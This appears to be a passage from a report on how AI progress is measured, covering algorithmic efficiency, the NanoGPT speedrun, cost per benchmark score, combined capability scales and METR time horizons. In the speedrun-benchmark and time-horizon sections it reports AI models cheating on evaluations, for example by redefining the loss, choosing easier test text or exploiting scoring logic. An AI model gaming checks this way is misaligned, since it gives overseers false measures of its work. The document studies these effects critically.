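| Ho's own guess, 2026 | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 1 |

The ranges matter more than the central figures. At 2-fold a year, the task would still need 125 units after three years, and at 50-fold it would need 0.008, a more than 15,000-fold difference. Ho's guess is also meant to include *post-training*, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model, which the two studies cover poorly or not at all.

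The estimates are uncertain partly because companies seldom publish how much computation they used. Some researchers pick a narrow band of ability and plot the computation used by each new model that reaches it, but they often have only a few points. GPT-5, for example, came out about a month after a rival model, Grok 4, and did about as well with roughly a fifth of the training computation. Extrapolating this one comparison over a year would give a 5¹²-fold improvement, or about 244 million-fold. Other researchers fit a statistical model to many systems at once. Ho's 2024 study, which used this method, assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given date, an assumption Ho now calls clearly false. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting it could lower the estimated growth rate by a factor of up to nine.

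Some of the measured efficiency gains may also come from gaming the test. A model trained on material that closely resembles the test will reach the fixed score with less computation, even if it is no better at anything else. Ho thinks this makes the measured rates somewhat too high, but can't say by how much.

### Which ideas deserve the credit?

A steep yearly gain suggests that researchers keep finding better methods. Ho's 2024 study implied that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this estimate and tried to identify the methods behind it. They took a small modern language model, removed one innovation at a time, such as a newer way of representing word order, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same performance.

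Most of the innovations had less than a twofold effect. If their separate effects simply multiplied, the modern model would be 21.7 times as efficient as the type of network that preceded it. The measured figure was only 7.9, presumably because some of the innovations fix the same weaknesses. Even with published estimates for changes the team didn't test, such as better training text, the total was about 76, far below 22,000.

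Most of the missing gain seems to appear only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained both transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and older networks called LSTMs at a range of sizes. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. They then extrapolated this trend to the size of a leading training run in 2023.

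| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352-fold |
| Better balance between the size of the model and the amount of text | 3.7-fold |
| Innovations that help equally at every size | 2.6-fold |
| All together | about 3,360-fold |

On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, the first two changes account for 88% of the total. A factor of about 6.5 remains unexplained.

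If this is right, much of the measured progress came from applying more computation to a few ideas. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains the same advanced transformer design every year, using more computation each time. The design's efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but it doesn't grow relative to a plainer transformer, because the design is always twice as efficient as that one. The developer has had no new ideas during this time. A rising efficiency curve therefore doesn't show that researchers are still making discoveries, and its slope depends on which older method is used for comparison.

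Good ideas are also hard to recognize when their benefits depend on scale. A small trial would have shown that the transformer was useful, but not that it would matter far more than everything else on the list. Some methods may do worse than existing ones in small trials but better in large ones, and a laboratory without a large computer would discard them.

The 3,360 figure is uncertain, though, because the experiments used small models. The largest transformer had 29 million *parameters*, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and leading models are thousands of times larger. Ho points out that an earlier version of the paper extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain when the team made the difference between the two trends 25% larger or smaller, but nobody has tested LSTMs at close to modern sizes.

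Others give most of the credit to better training text. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, compares two open models. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while the newer Qwen3 also learned from vast amounts of artificial mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, chosen to make it do well on tests. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tried to separate the effects of text and model design by training small models on different combinations of published designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. At the largest size they tried, newer text reduced the computation needed 12-fold, and newer designs reduced it 3.7-fold. The newest design and text together reduced it 15-fold over the six years, or about 1.57-fold a year. As with the innovations that Gundlach and colleagues removed, the combined gain is much less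 than the product of the separate gains, which would be 44-fold.

Patel and Han's result depends on their test, a set of fairly easy questions, mostly multiple-choice. Models trained on a large collection that included scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code did worse on it than models trained on an older and much smaller collection of web pages. The order might well have been different on a programming test.

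### The NanoGPT speedrun

A public contest avoids some of these problems by fixing the data and the hardware as well as the score. In the NanoGPT speedrun, which the programmer Keller Jordan runs, competitors train a small language model of about 124 million parameters on eight NVIDIA H100 chips. The winner is whoever takes the least time to get the model's *loss* down to 3.28 on text it did not train on.

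Loss is the average of ln(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of about 1 in 27 would have a loss of 3.28.

The early times in this table come from the contest's own list, which BlinkDL reproduces in *Modded-NanoGPT-RWKV*.

| Date | Time in minutes | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 | starting program, by Andrej Karpathy |
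| June 2024 | 31.4 | more modern design, better-tuned training |
| 4 October 2024 | 24.9 | Muon, a new optimizer |
| 14 October 2024 | 15.2 | further changes to the design |
| 10 November 2024 | 7.2 | extra shortcuts between layers, larger adjustments at each step |
| January 2025 | about 3 | faster attention and less precise arithmetic, among others |
| Autumn 2025 | 2.3 | many small changes |
| March 2026 | 1.4 | new attention method and use of word pairs, among others |

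An optimizer is the rule for adjusting a model's parameters after each batch of text. An ordinary adjustment can be large in a few directions and tiny in all the others. The optimizer Muon evens out the adjustment so that it is about the same size in every direction. With Muon, the model in this contest needed about two-thirds as much text to reach the same loss, and the extra arithmetic added less than 2% to the running time.

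METR (2026), an organization that tests what AI systems can do, used an AI model to help classify the first 77 records by how original they were. As with the jumps that AI Impacts measured, the largest gains did not come from the most important advances. METR names only Muon as a "breakthrough", because developers of much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, later adopted it. Yet Muon cut the record by only 21% when it was introduced. Switching to FlexAttention, a newly released software tool, brought a 30% speedup, but METR classed it as a fairly shallow change. Shallow and moderate changes together made training about 21 times faster, out of a total speedup of 31 times.

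The estimated rate of progress also depends on the starting date. A 31-fold gain in 22 months is about 6.5-fold a year, close to Epoch AI's main estimate. But most of the first 20 records used techniques that had already been published, so competitors were catching up on several years of work. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (Gundlach, 2026) spreads the gain over the seven years since OpenAI released GPT-2, the model the contest is based on, and gets about 1.6-fold a year. After the first 20 records, competitors relied more on their own ideas, and METR judged that a third of the later records introduced something new.

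The contest's record stayed near 3 minutes from January to July 2025, then fell by about 20% in three months, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*.

It is harder to establish whether the gains carry over to larger models. Jordan accepted that some of the methods probably would not. But when he applied the October 2024 version to a model of 1.5 billion parameters, it matched the largest GPT-2 on a test of common sense at a cost of $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's program. Gundlach suspects that some later tricks, such as particular training settings, work only at the model size used in the contest.

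Karpathy has since used many of the contest's methods in another project. In a note that Willison (2026) quotes, Karpathy estimates that matching GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 in January 2026. The cost fell by a factor of 2.5 a year, but this was due to cheaper chips and better training text as well as better methods.

### A benchmark that is meant to be research

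Most tests of AI models use problems that people have already solved. Even *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), which draws on the same contest, tests whether AI agents can reproduce 19 known records. In *Progress over Points*, Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025) proposed that benchmarks instead set goals researchers already want to reach, so that a better score is itself a scientific result, and they turned the speedrun into an example of such a benchmark.

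Jin and colleagues' system starts from the best known training program and asks a language model to change it. The system runs the new program and records the loss, the time and details such as which steps took longest, then uses the better programs as starting points for further changes. After 20 rounds, they began asking the model to describe an original idea in words before writing any code. This produced many more broken programs but also the fastest ones.

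They ran this for 90 rounds with OpenAI's o3, which wrote about 900 programs. The best took 172.68 seconds, 1.4% less than the human record at the time of 175.2. Its main change was to store some of the model's largest tables of numbers less precisely. In shorter runs, Claude 4 reached 173.28 seconds, GPT-5 174.48 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 174.78.

A model free to rewrite the whole program can also cheat by choosing easier text for the final check, redefining the loss so that it comes out lower, or letting the trained model look ahead at the words it is supposed to predict. Jin and colleagues mention programs that exploited the scoring logic, but they don't report how many. Their system overrides the program's choice of text and its loss calculation, and locks the part that prevents looking ahead. This also rules out honest improvements to the loss calculation, which they considered an acceptable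 tradeoff.

The result is real progress only if the gain is more than luck. Training times vary from run to run, so the fastest of 900 programs will probably look better than it is. In *Expenditure horizon* (2026), METR had several AI models try to improve a record of 85.56 seconds, then timed their final programs again. The apparent gains by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, but two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made real improvements.

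METR also compared the models' spending with the cost of human work. It interviewed two frequent competitors and estimated that each 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labour. The AI models could do better than people on small budgets, but people became better value above a threshold of at most about $3,000. If the 1.4% gain in *Progress over Points* was real, it was worth about $3,500 of human labour at that rate.

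Agents have since become much better at the contest without contributing much that is new. Prime Intellect reported in May 2026 that its agents had made about 10,000 runs on a version that counts training steps instead of time. The agents got the count down to 2,930 steps, against a human record of 2,990. They were good at tuning settings and combining known methods but produced few new ideas. When Prime Intellect tried newer models in August, without internet access, some did much better than others, but none found a fundamentally new method.

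So a better score on this benchmark is a real engineering result if it holds up when the run is timed again. Jin and colleagues make the stronger claim that progress on the benchmark is progress on the science. That is true for an idea like Muon that works elsewhere, but not for a setting that saves two seconds on one small model.

### The price of a score

Most people use AI models trained by others, so they care more about the price of running a model than the cost of training it. In *The Price of Progress*, a NeurIPS study, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) combined test results with old price lists from April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a test by the price per token, because a reasoning model with a low price per token can use so many tokens that it is still expensive to run.

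They estimated how fast the price of a given score fell among the models that offered the best value.

| Test | Yearly fall in price | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME practice problems (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 |

The software estimate is compatible with no fall at all. An earlier abstract of *The Price of Progress* simply called that trend uncertain.

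Prices can also fall because companies accept lower profits or because chips get cheaper, so the researchers tried to isolate the effect of better methods. They looked at models that anyone may download and run, since competition should keep the prices of these models close to the cost of computing. Among them, the price of a given score on the science test fell 4.6-fold a year. Chips of a given performance got about 30% cheaper each year, which is a 1.43-fold fall (1/0.7). Dividing 4.6 by 1.43 leaves a price fall of about 3.2-fold a year due to better methods.

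That figure measures the computation needed to use a model, while the 3-fold estimate in Ho's 2024 study measures the computation needed to train one, so the first doesn't confirm the second. Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that savings in use come mostly from *distillation*, in which developers train a small model on the output of a large one. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's ability with about 3% of its training computation. Distillation saves the user computation, but someone first had to pay to train the larger model.

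The cost of running the best available model rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, even as the price of any given score fell. Both can happen at once. If computation becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly higher score takes 100 times as much of it, setting a new record costs ten times as much as before.

Among the best-value models, scores on the science test improved only about half as fast once Gundlach and colleagues allowed for the higher prices. The difference was much smaller for mathematics and software. The science result is less clear because allowing for price made no difference among the models that set records, though there were only seven of those.

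### Abilities that had no earlier price

All these comparisons need an older system that reached the same level. No earlier model had proved the cycle double cover conjecture when GPT-5.6 Sol did, so nobody can say how much more efficient GPT-5.6 Sol was. Researchers can sometimes estimate what an older method would have needed. One estimate that Ho cites equates the change to reasoning models with about ten times as much training computation, but it used science and mathematics tests on which older models already had partial success.

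Efficiency measurements can also undervalue work that makes a new ability possible. Patel and Han suspect that the main benefit of newer model designs was to let developers train much larger models. As a network grows, its calculations can become unstable, memory can run out, and training can become impossibly slow. A method that prevents these problems may save no compute on a small model that doesn't have them. In Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues' experiments, some changes that make training more reliable had only a small effect on efficiency.

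Distillation, by contrast, can greatly reduce the cost of a known ability without producing a model that does anything new, so a field could record rapid gains in efficiency while its best systems did not improve. The plot that Martínez-Plumed and colleagues proposed separates gains in efficiency from gains in ability. A cheaper way to reach an old score moves the front towards lower cost, while a system that outperforms all earlier ones extends the top of the front, whatever its cost.

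## Combined scales, task length and ability profiles

Many AI tests saturate within a year or two, too soon to show a long-run trend. Researchers have therefore looked for measures of ability that can outlast any single test. Some combine results from many tests into one scale, some measure how long people would take to do the tasks a model can complete, and some score each mental ability separately.

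### Joining many tests

A test can separate only models that score somewhere in its middle range. The first two GPT models would both score zero on research-level mathematics, although the second was much better. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, linked tests through the models that had taken several of them. They had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, less than a fifth of the possible pairings. They assumed that

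score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

Here *C* is the model's ability and *D* is the test's difficulty, on the same scale. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts the difference between them into a score between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve, so a model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. The slope α sets how sharply scores on that test rise with ability. A program finds the values of *C*, *D* and α that best fit all the known scores.

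For example, suppose two tests each have an α of 1 and the easy one has a difficulty of 0. Model X has taken only the easy test, model Z only the hard one, and model Y both.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 5% (predicted) | 0 |
| Y | 82% | 18% | 1.5 |
| Z | 95% (predicted) | 50% | 3 |

Y's 82% on the easy test puts its ability at 1.5. Its 18% on the hard test puts that test's difficulty 1.5 units above Y's ability, at 3. Z scored 50% on the hard test, so its ability is also 3. X and Z have no test in common, but they can still be compared on the scale, which can also be used to predict their scores on tests they didn't take.

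On this scale, the ability of the best models rose roughly linearly, by about 0.55 units a year. Ho and colleagues used the same data to estimate a 6-fold yearly gain in efficiency. Epoch AI now publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a different zero and unit. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee reports scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Astra's lead is larger on mathematics tests alone, but Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164 on software tests. The overall ranking therefore depends partly on how many tests of each kind the index includes. Splitting one test into two similar halves would nearly double its influence.

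A high score on the index also doesn't guarantee good work in practice. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees, not even the two with the highest index scores.

### Detecting a change of speed

Ho and colleagues also wanted early warning of a sudden speed-up, which might happen if AI systems took over AI research. They simulated years of test results in which progress suddenly doubled in speed, then looked for a bend in the trend of estimated abilities. With moderate noise, and when the speed-up affected all models, the method detected the doubling within two to three months.

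It also raised false alarms 38% of the time, on average, in simulations with no speed-up. If progress really doubled in speed in 10 of 100 periods and the method caught every case, it would also raise about 34 false alarms in the other 90, so fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be real. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further.

In the real data, the best models' ability grew by 0.35 units a year before the spring of 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. The acceleration began several months before the first reasoning models appeared. Some of it may be due to the tests, because many new ones appeared in 2024 in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, the subjects where developers were improving their models most.

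METR has since used Anthropic's version of the index to look for a further speed-up. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought AI had probably caused much of the increase but had no decisive evidence. METR's broader estimate is that progress has roughly doubled in speed, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check METR's explanation for the increase.

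### The length of task a model can finish

METR's own measure uses human working time. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays specialists to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the human time increases. The curve has the form

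chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the model's horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. If *h* is two hours and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a 30-minute task, a 50% chance with a two-hour task and a 20% chance with an eight-hour task. This is the same S-shaped curve as in the combined scale, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty.

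The horizon measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, not a model, and models usually finish several times faster. The human times are for a skilled person who is new to the project, so someone who knows it well would often be faster. The tasks come mainly from programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the results.

METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was using in spring 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, was below that limit at 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Timothy Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had few failures from which to estimate the limit of its ability. Saturation makes METR's estimates very uncertain, whereas on an ordinary test it causes scores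 to bunch together near the maximum. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed one estimate for this model from 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published in November and added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. An increase from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 to 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra, about seven months later, would mean a doubling every four months, which fits the trend. But if the true figure for Opus 4.6 was 5 hours, the horizon doubled three times in those months, and if it was 66 hours, it did not grow at all. The trend over several years is much better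 established than the change between any two recent models.

### Why long tasks are hard to measure

Human comparisons are expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs for weeks to do it. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228, but the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose only from 14 to 31, and none took more than 30 hours.

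Horizon estimates also depend on the choice of curve. In a March note, METR (2026) estimated that reasonable alternatives could lower recent models' horizons by up to 35%. They could also double the 80% horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. In June, METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and scored the model's attempts to cheat.

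The human times are estimates, because people differ in speed and some fail. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with this uncertainty included. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. If every human time is twice its true value, every model's horizon is doubled too, and the growth rate stays the same. The growth rate would be wrong if the errors were larger for long tasks than for short ones, for example because METR gave the hardest tasks to its fastest people.

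Short, checkable tasks may also be a poor guide to long projects. In real workplaces, goals change, and people may disagree about whether someone did the job well. METR's November update included some tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and that its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model can have a week-long horizon on programming tasks and still have weaknesses like these.

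### Profiles instead of totals

Psychologists have long used batteries of tests to measure people's abilities separately. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to AI. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's. It scores ten abilities, based on a widely used theory of human intelligence, at up to ten points each.

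| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4, 2023 | GPT-5, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total more than doubled in 29 months, a trend that would reach 100 in early 2029 if it continued. But three of the ten abilities did not improve at all, and one of those, storing long-term memories, was still at zero. The trend in the total does not show when that will change.

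A model can partly make up for a missing ability by using another. GPT-5 could not retain what it learned between conversations, but a user could give it a large body of code to read each time. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this workaround is inefficient and fails when a project requires weeks of accumulated experience. They therefore recommend publishing the whole profile, because a system could score 90 in total and still be unable to form new memories.

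Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that giving every ability the same weight still treats intelligence as a flat checklist. A system that does very well on speed but can remember nothing new still gets nine points for speed, so the total lets speed compensate for missing memory. This objection counts against the total much more than against the profile. Ben Goertzel and Jared Wigmore's worry about partial progress also applies less here, since a profile can show seven good components and three missing ones. The components would still have to work together, which separate tests can't establish.

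Google DeepMind's framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), does not combine results into a total score. It lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. It also lists problem solving and social cognition, which combine several of the others. Evaluators would test a system on unpublished tasks for each faculty and give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school. They would then report the percentage of those people the system outperformed on each faculty.

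This makes the meaning of "human level" much clearer than a fixed points total does, but even an all-round result needs careful interpretation. Burnell and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that beats the median person on all ten faculties. Such a system would be more of an all-rounder than the typical person. If the faculties were independent in people, only one person in 1,024 would beat the median on all ten. Human abilities tend to go together, so the real share would be larger, but still well below half.

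The framework is still mostly a plan. Burnell and colleagues illustrate it with invented profiles and say that learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition lack good tests. Without those tests, a profile can be missing results for the abilities researchers most need to check for.

### Straight lines and accelerating curves

A higher score on any of these measures usually shows that one model is better than another, but not how much better, so whether progress looks slow can depend on the scale. The table uses the abilities that Ho and colleagues estimated and the horizons that Lee lists.

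| Model | Release | Ability on the combined scale | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.60 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 2.28 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.65 | 3 hours |

Between the second and third models, ability on the combined scale grew about 1.4 times as fast per month as between the first and second, while the time horizon grew about ten times as fast. Progress therefore looks fairly steady on the combined scale but explosive when measured by time horizon.

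The two scales even agree closely about which models are better. Ho and colleagues convert one to the other with the formula

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69*C* − 4.58)

An increase of 0.55 units a year on the combined scale multiplies the horizon by about 7.6 each year, so the horizon grows exponentially while the combined score rises in a straight line. Sinha and colleagues' formula for consecutive steps suggests how this can happen. When a model's error rate per step falls by one percentage point, from 2% to 1%, the length of the task it can finish doubles.

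Neither scale is clearly right. On the combined scale, a rise from 50% to 73% on a test counts as much as a rise from 88% to 95%, because the researchers chose a curve with that property. Hours are a natural unit of work, but not necessarily of ability. Lee reports that Opus 4.6's horizon was twice that of the previous leader, released two months earlier. If hours measured ability directly, AI would have advanced as much in those two months as in its entire previous history.

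Taking the logarithm of the hours doesn't fully solve the problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of the growth from GPT-4's 4 minutes to o1's 40 fell within this easier range, so the horizon probably exaggerates that advance compared with later ones. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* adds that the measurements so far aren't enough to determine which type of growth curve horizons follow.

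Early thermometers had a similar problem. Mercury and alcohol expand unevenly as they warm, and not in the same way. Thermometers filled with them could rank two baths the same way and match at the freezing and boiling points of water, yet differ on whether a bath was exactly halfway between those points. Nobody could say which liquid was right until the 19th century, when Lord Kelvin used thermodynamics to define temperature independently of any liquid, based on the heat that an ideal engine takes in and gives out. AI has no comparable theory of ability, so researchers can't yet say which scale has equal steps.

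### What survives a change of scale

Many useful statements about progress hold even if the steps on a scale aren't equal. If a new model is better than an old one, it stays better on any scale that preserves their order. The choice of units therefore can't make progress appear to stop completely, though a saturated test can. The units also don't affect how many months one laboratory takes to match another, or the cost of reaching a fixed score.

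A sudden change of speed also survives conversion to another scale. Suppose ability grows by 0.35 units a year until a certain date and by 0.69 afterwards. At that date the models are at a single point on the scale, so any smooth conversion multiplies the speeds just before and just after it by the same amount, and the second is still about twice the first. A gradual speed-up may not survive, because measuring it means comparing models at distant points on the scale, where a unit may mean something different. A scale itself can also bend where one group of tests takes over from another, which is why the change in 2024 is hard to interpret.

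A scale can also be useful if it predicts results that were not used to build it. The combined scale accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single tests with enough data. This is encouraging, but both measures rely heavily on mathematics, programming and other tasks that a computer can mark, so their agreement is weaker evidence about abilities that neither tests.

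### A fast score and new ideas

Scores on many of AI's headline benchmarks now rise quickly. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for. An agent's score is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2, it reported that the model scored 41.3% at high effort, and that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

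The score is the share of projects done acceptably, which clients can understand, but it gives no credit for a project that is nearly right. If every project took ten independent steps, raising the success rate per step from 69% to 92% would raise the score from 2.5% to 41.3%. A 16-fold increase in 13 months could therefore come from a much smaller improvement in reliability.

The rise is also weak evidence of how many new ideas were behind it. Larger models, training on similar work, more computation per project and better software around the model could all contribute. To find out how much each contributes, developers would have to change one at a time and keep the rest fixed, as Microsoft's researchers did in 2011 when they put a deep network into an existing speech recognizer.

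A language model did two-fifths of the projects acceptably thirteen months after the original score of 2.5% in October 2025. A critic could reasonably have taken the original score as a sign that language models lacked something essential for paid work, and that finding it might take many years. The later result counts against that reading, because for the projects the model did acceptably, either nothing essential was missing or developers found it within about a year.
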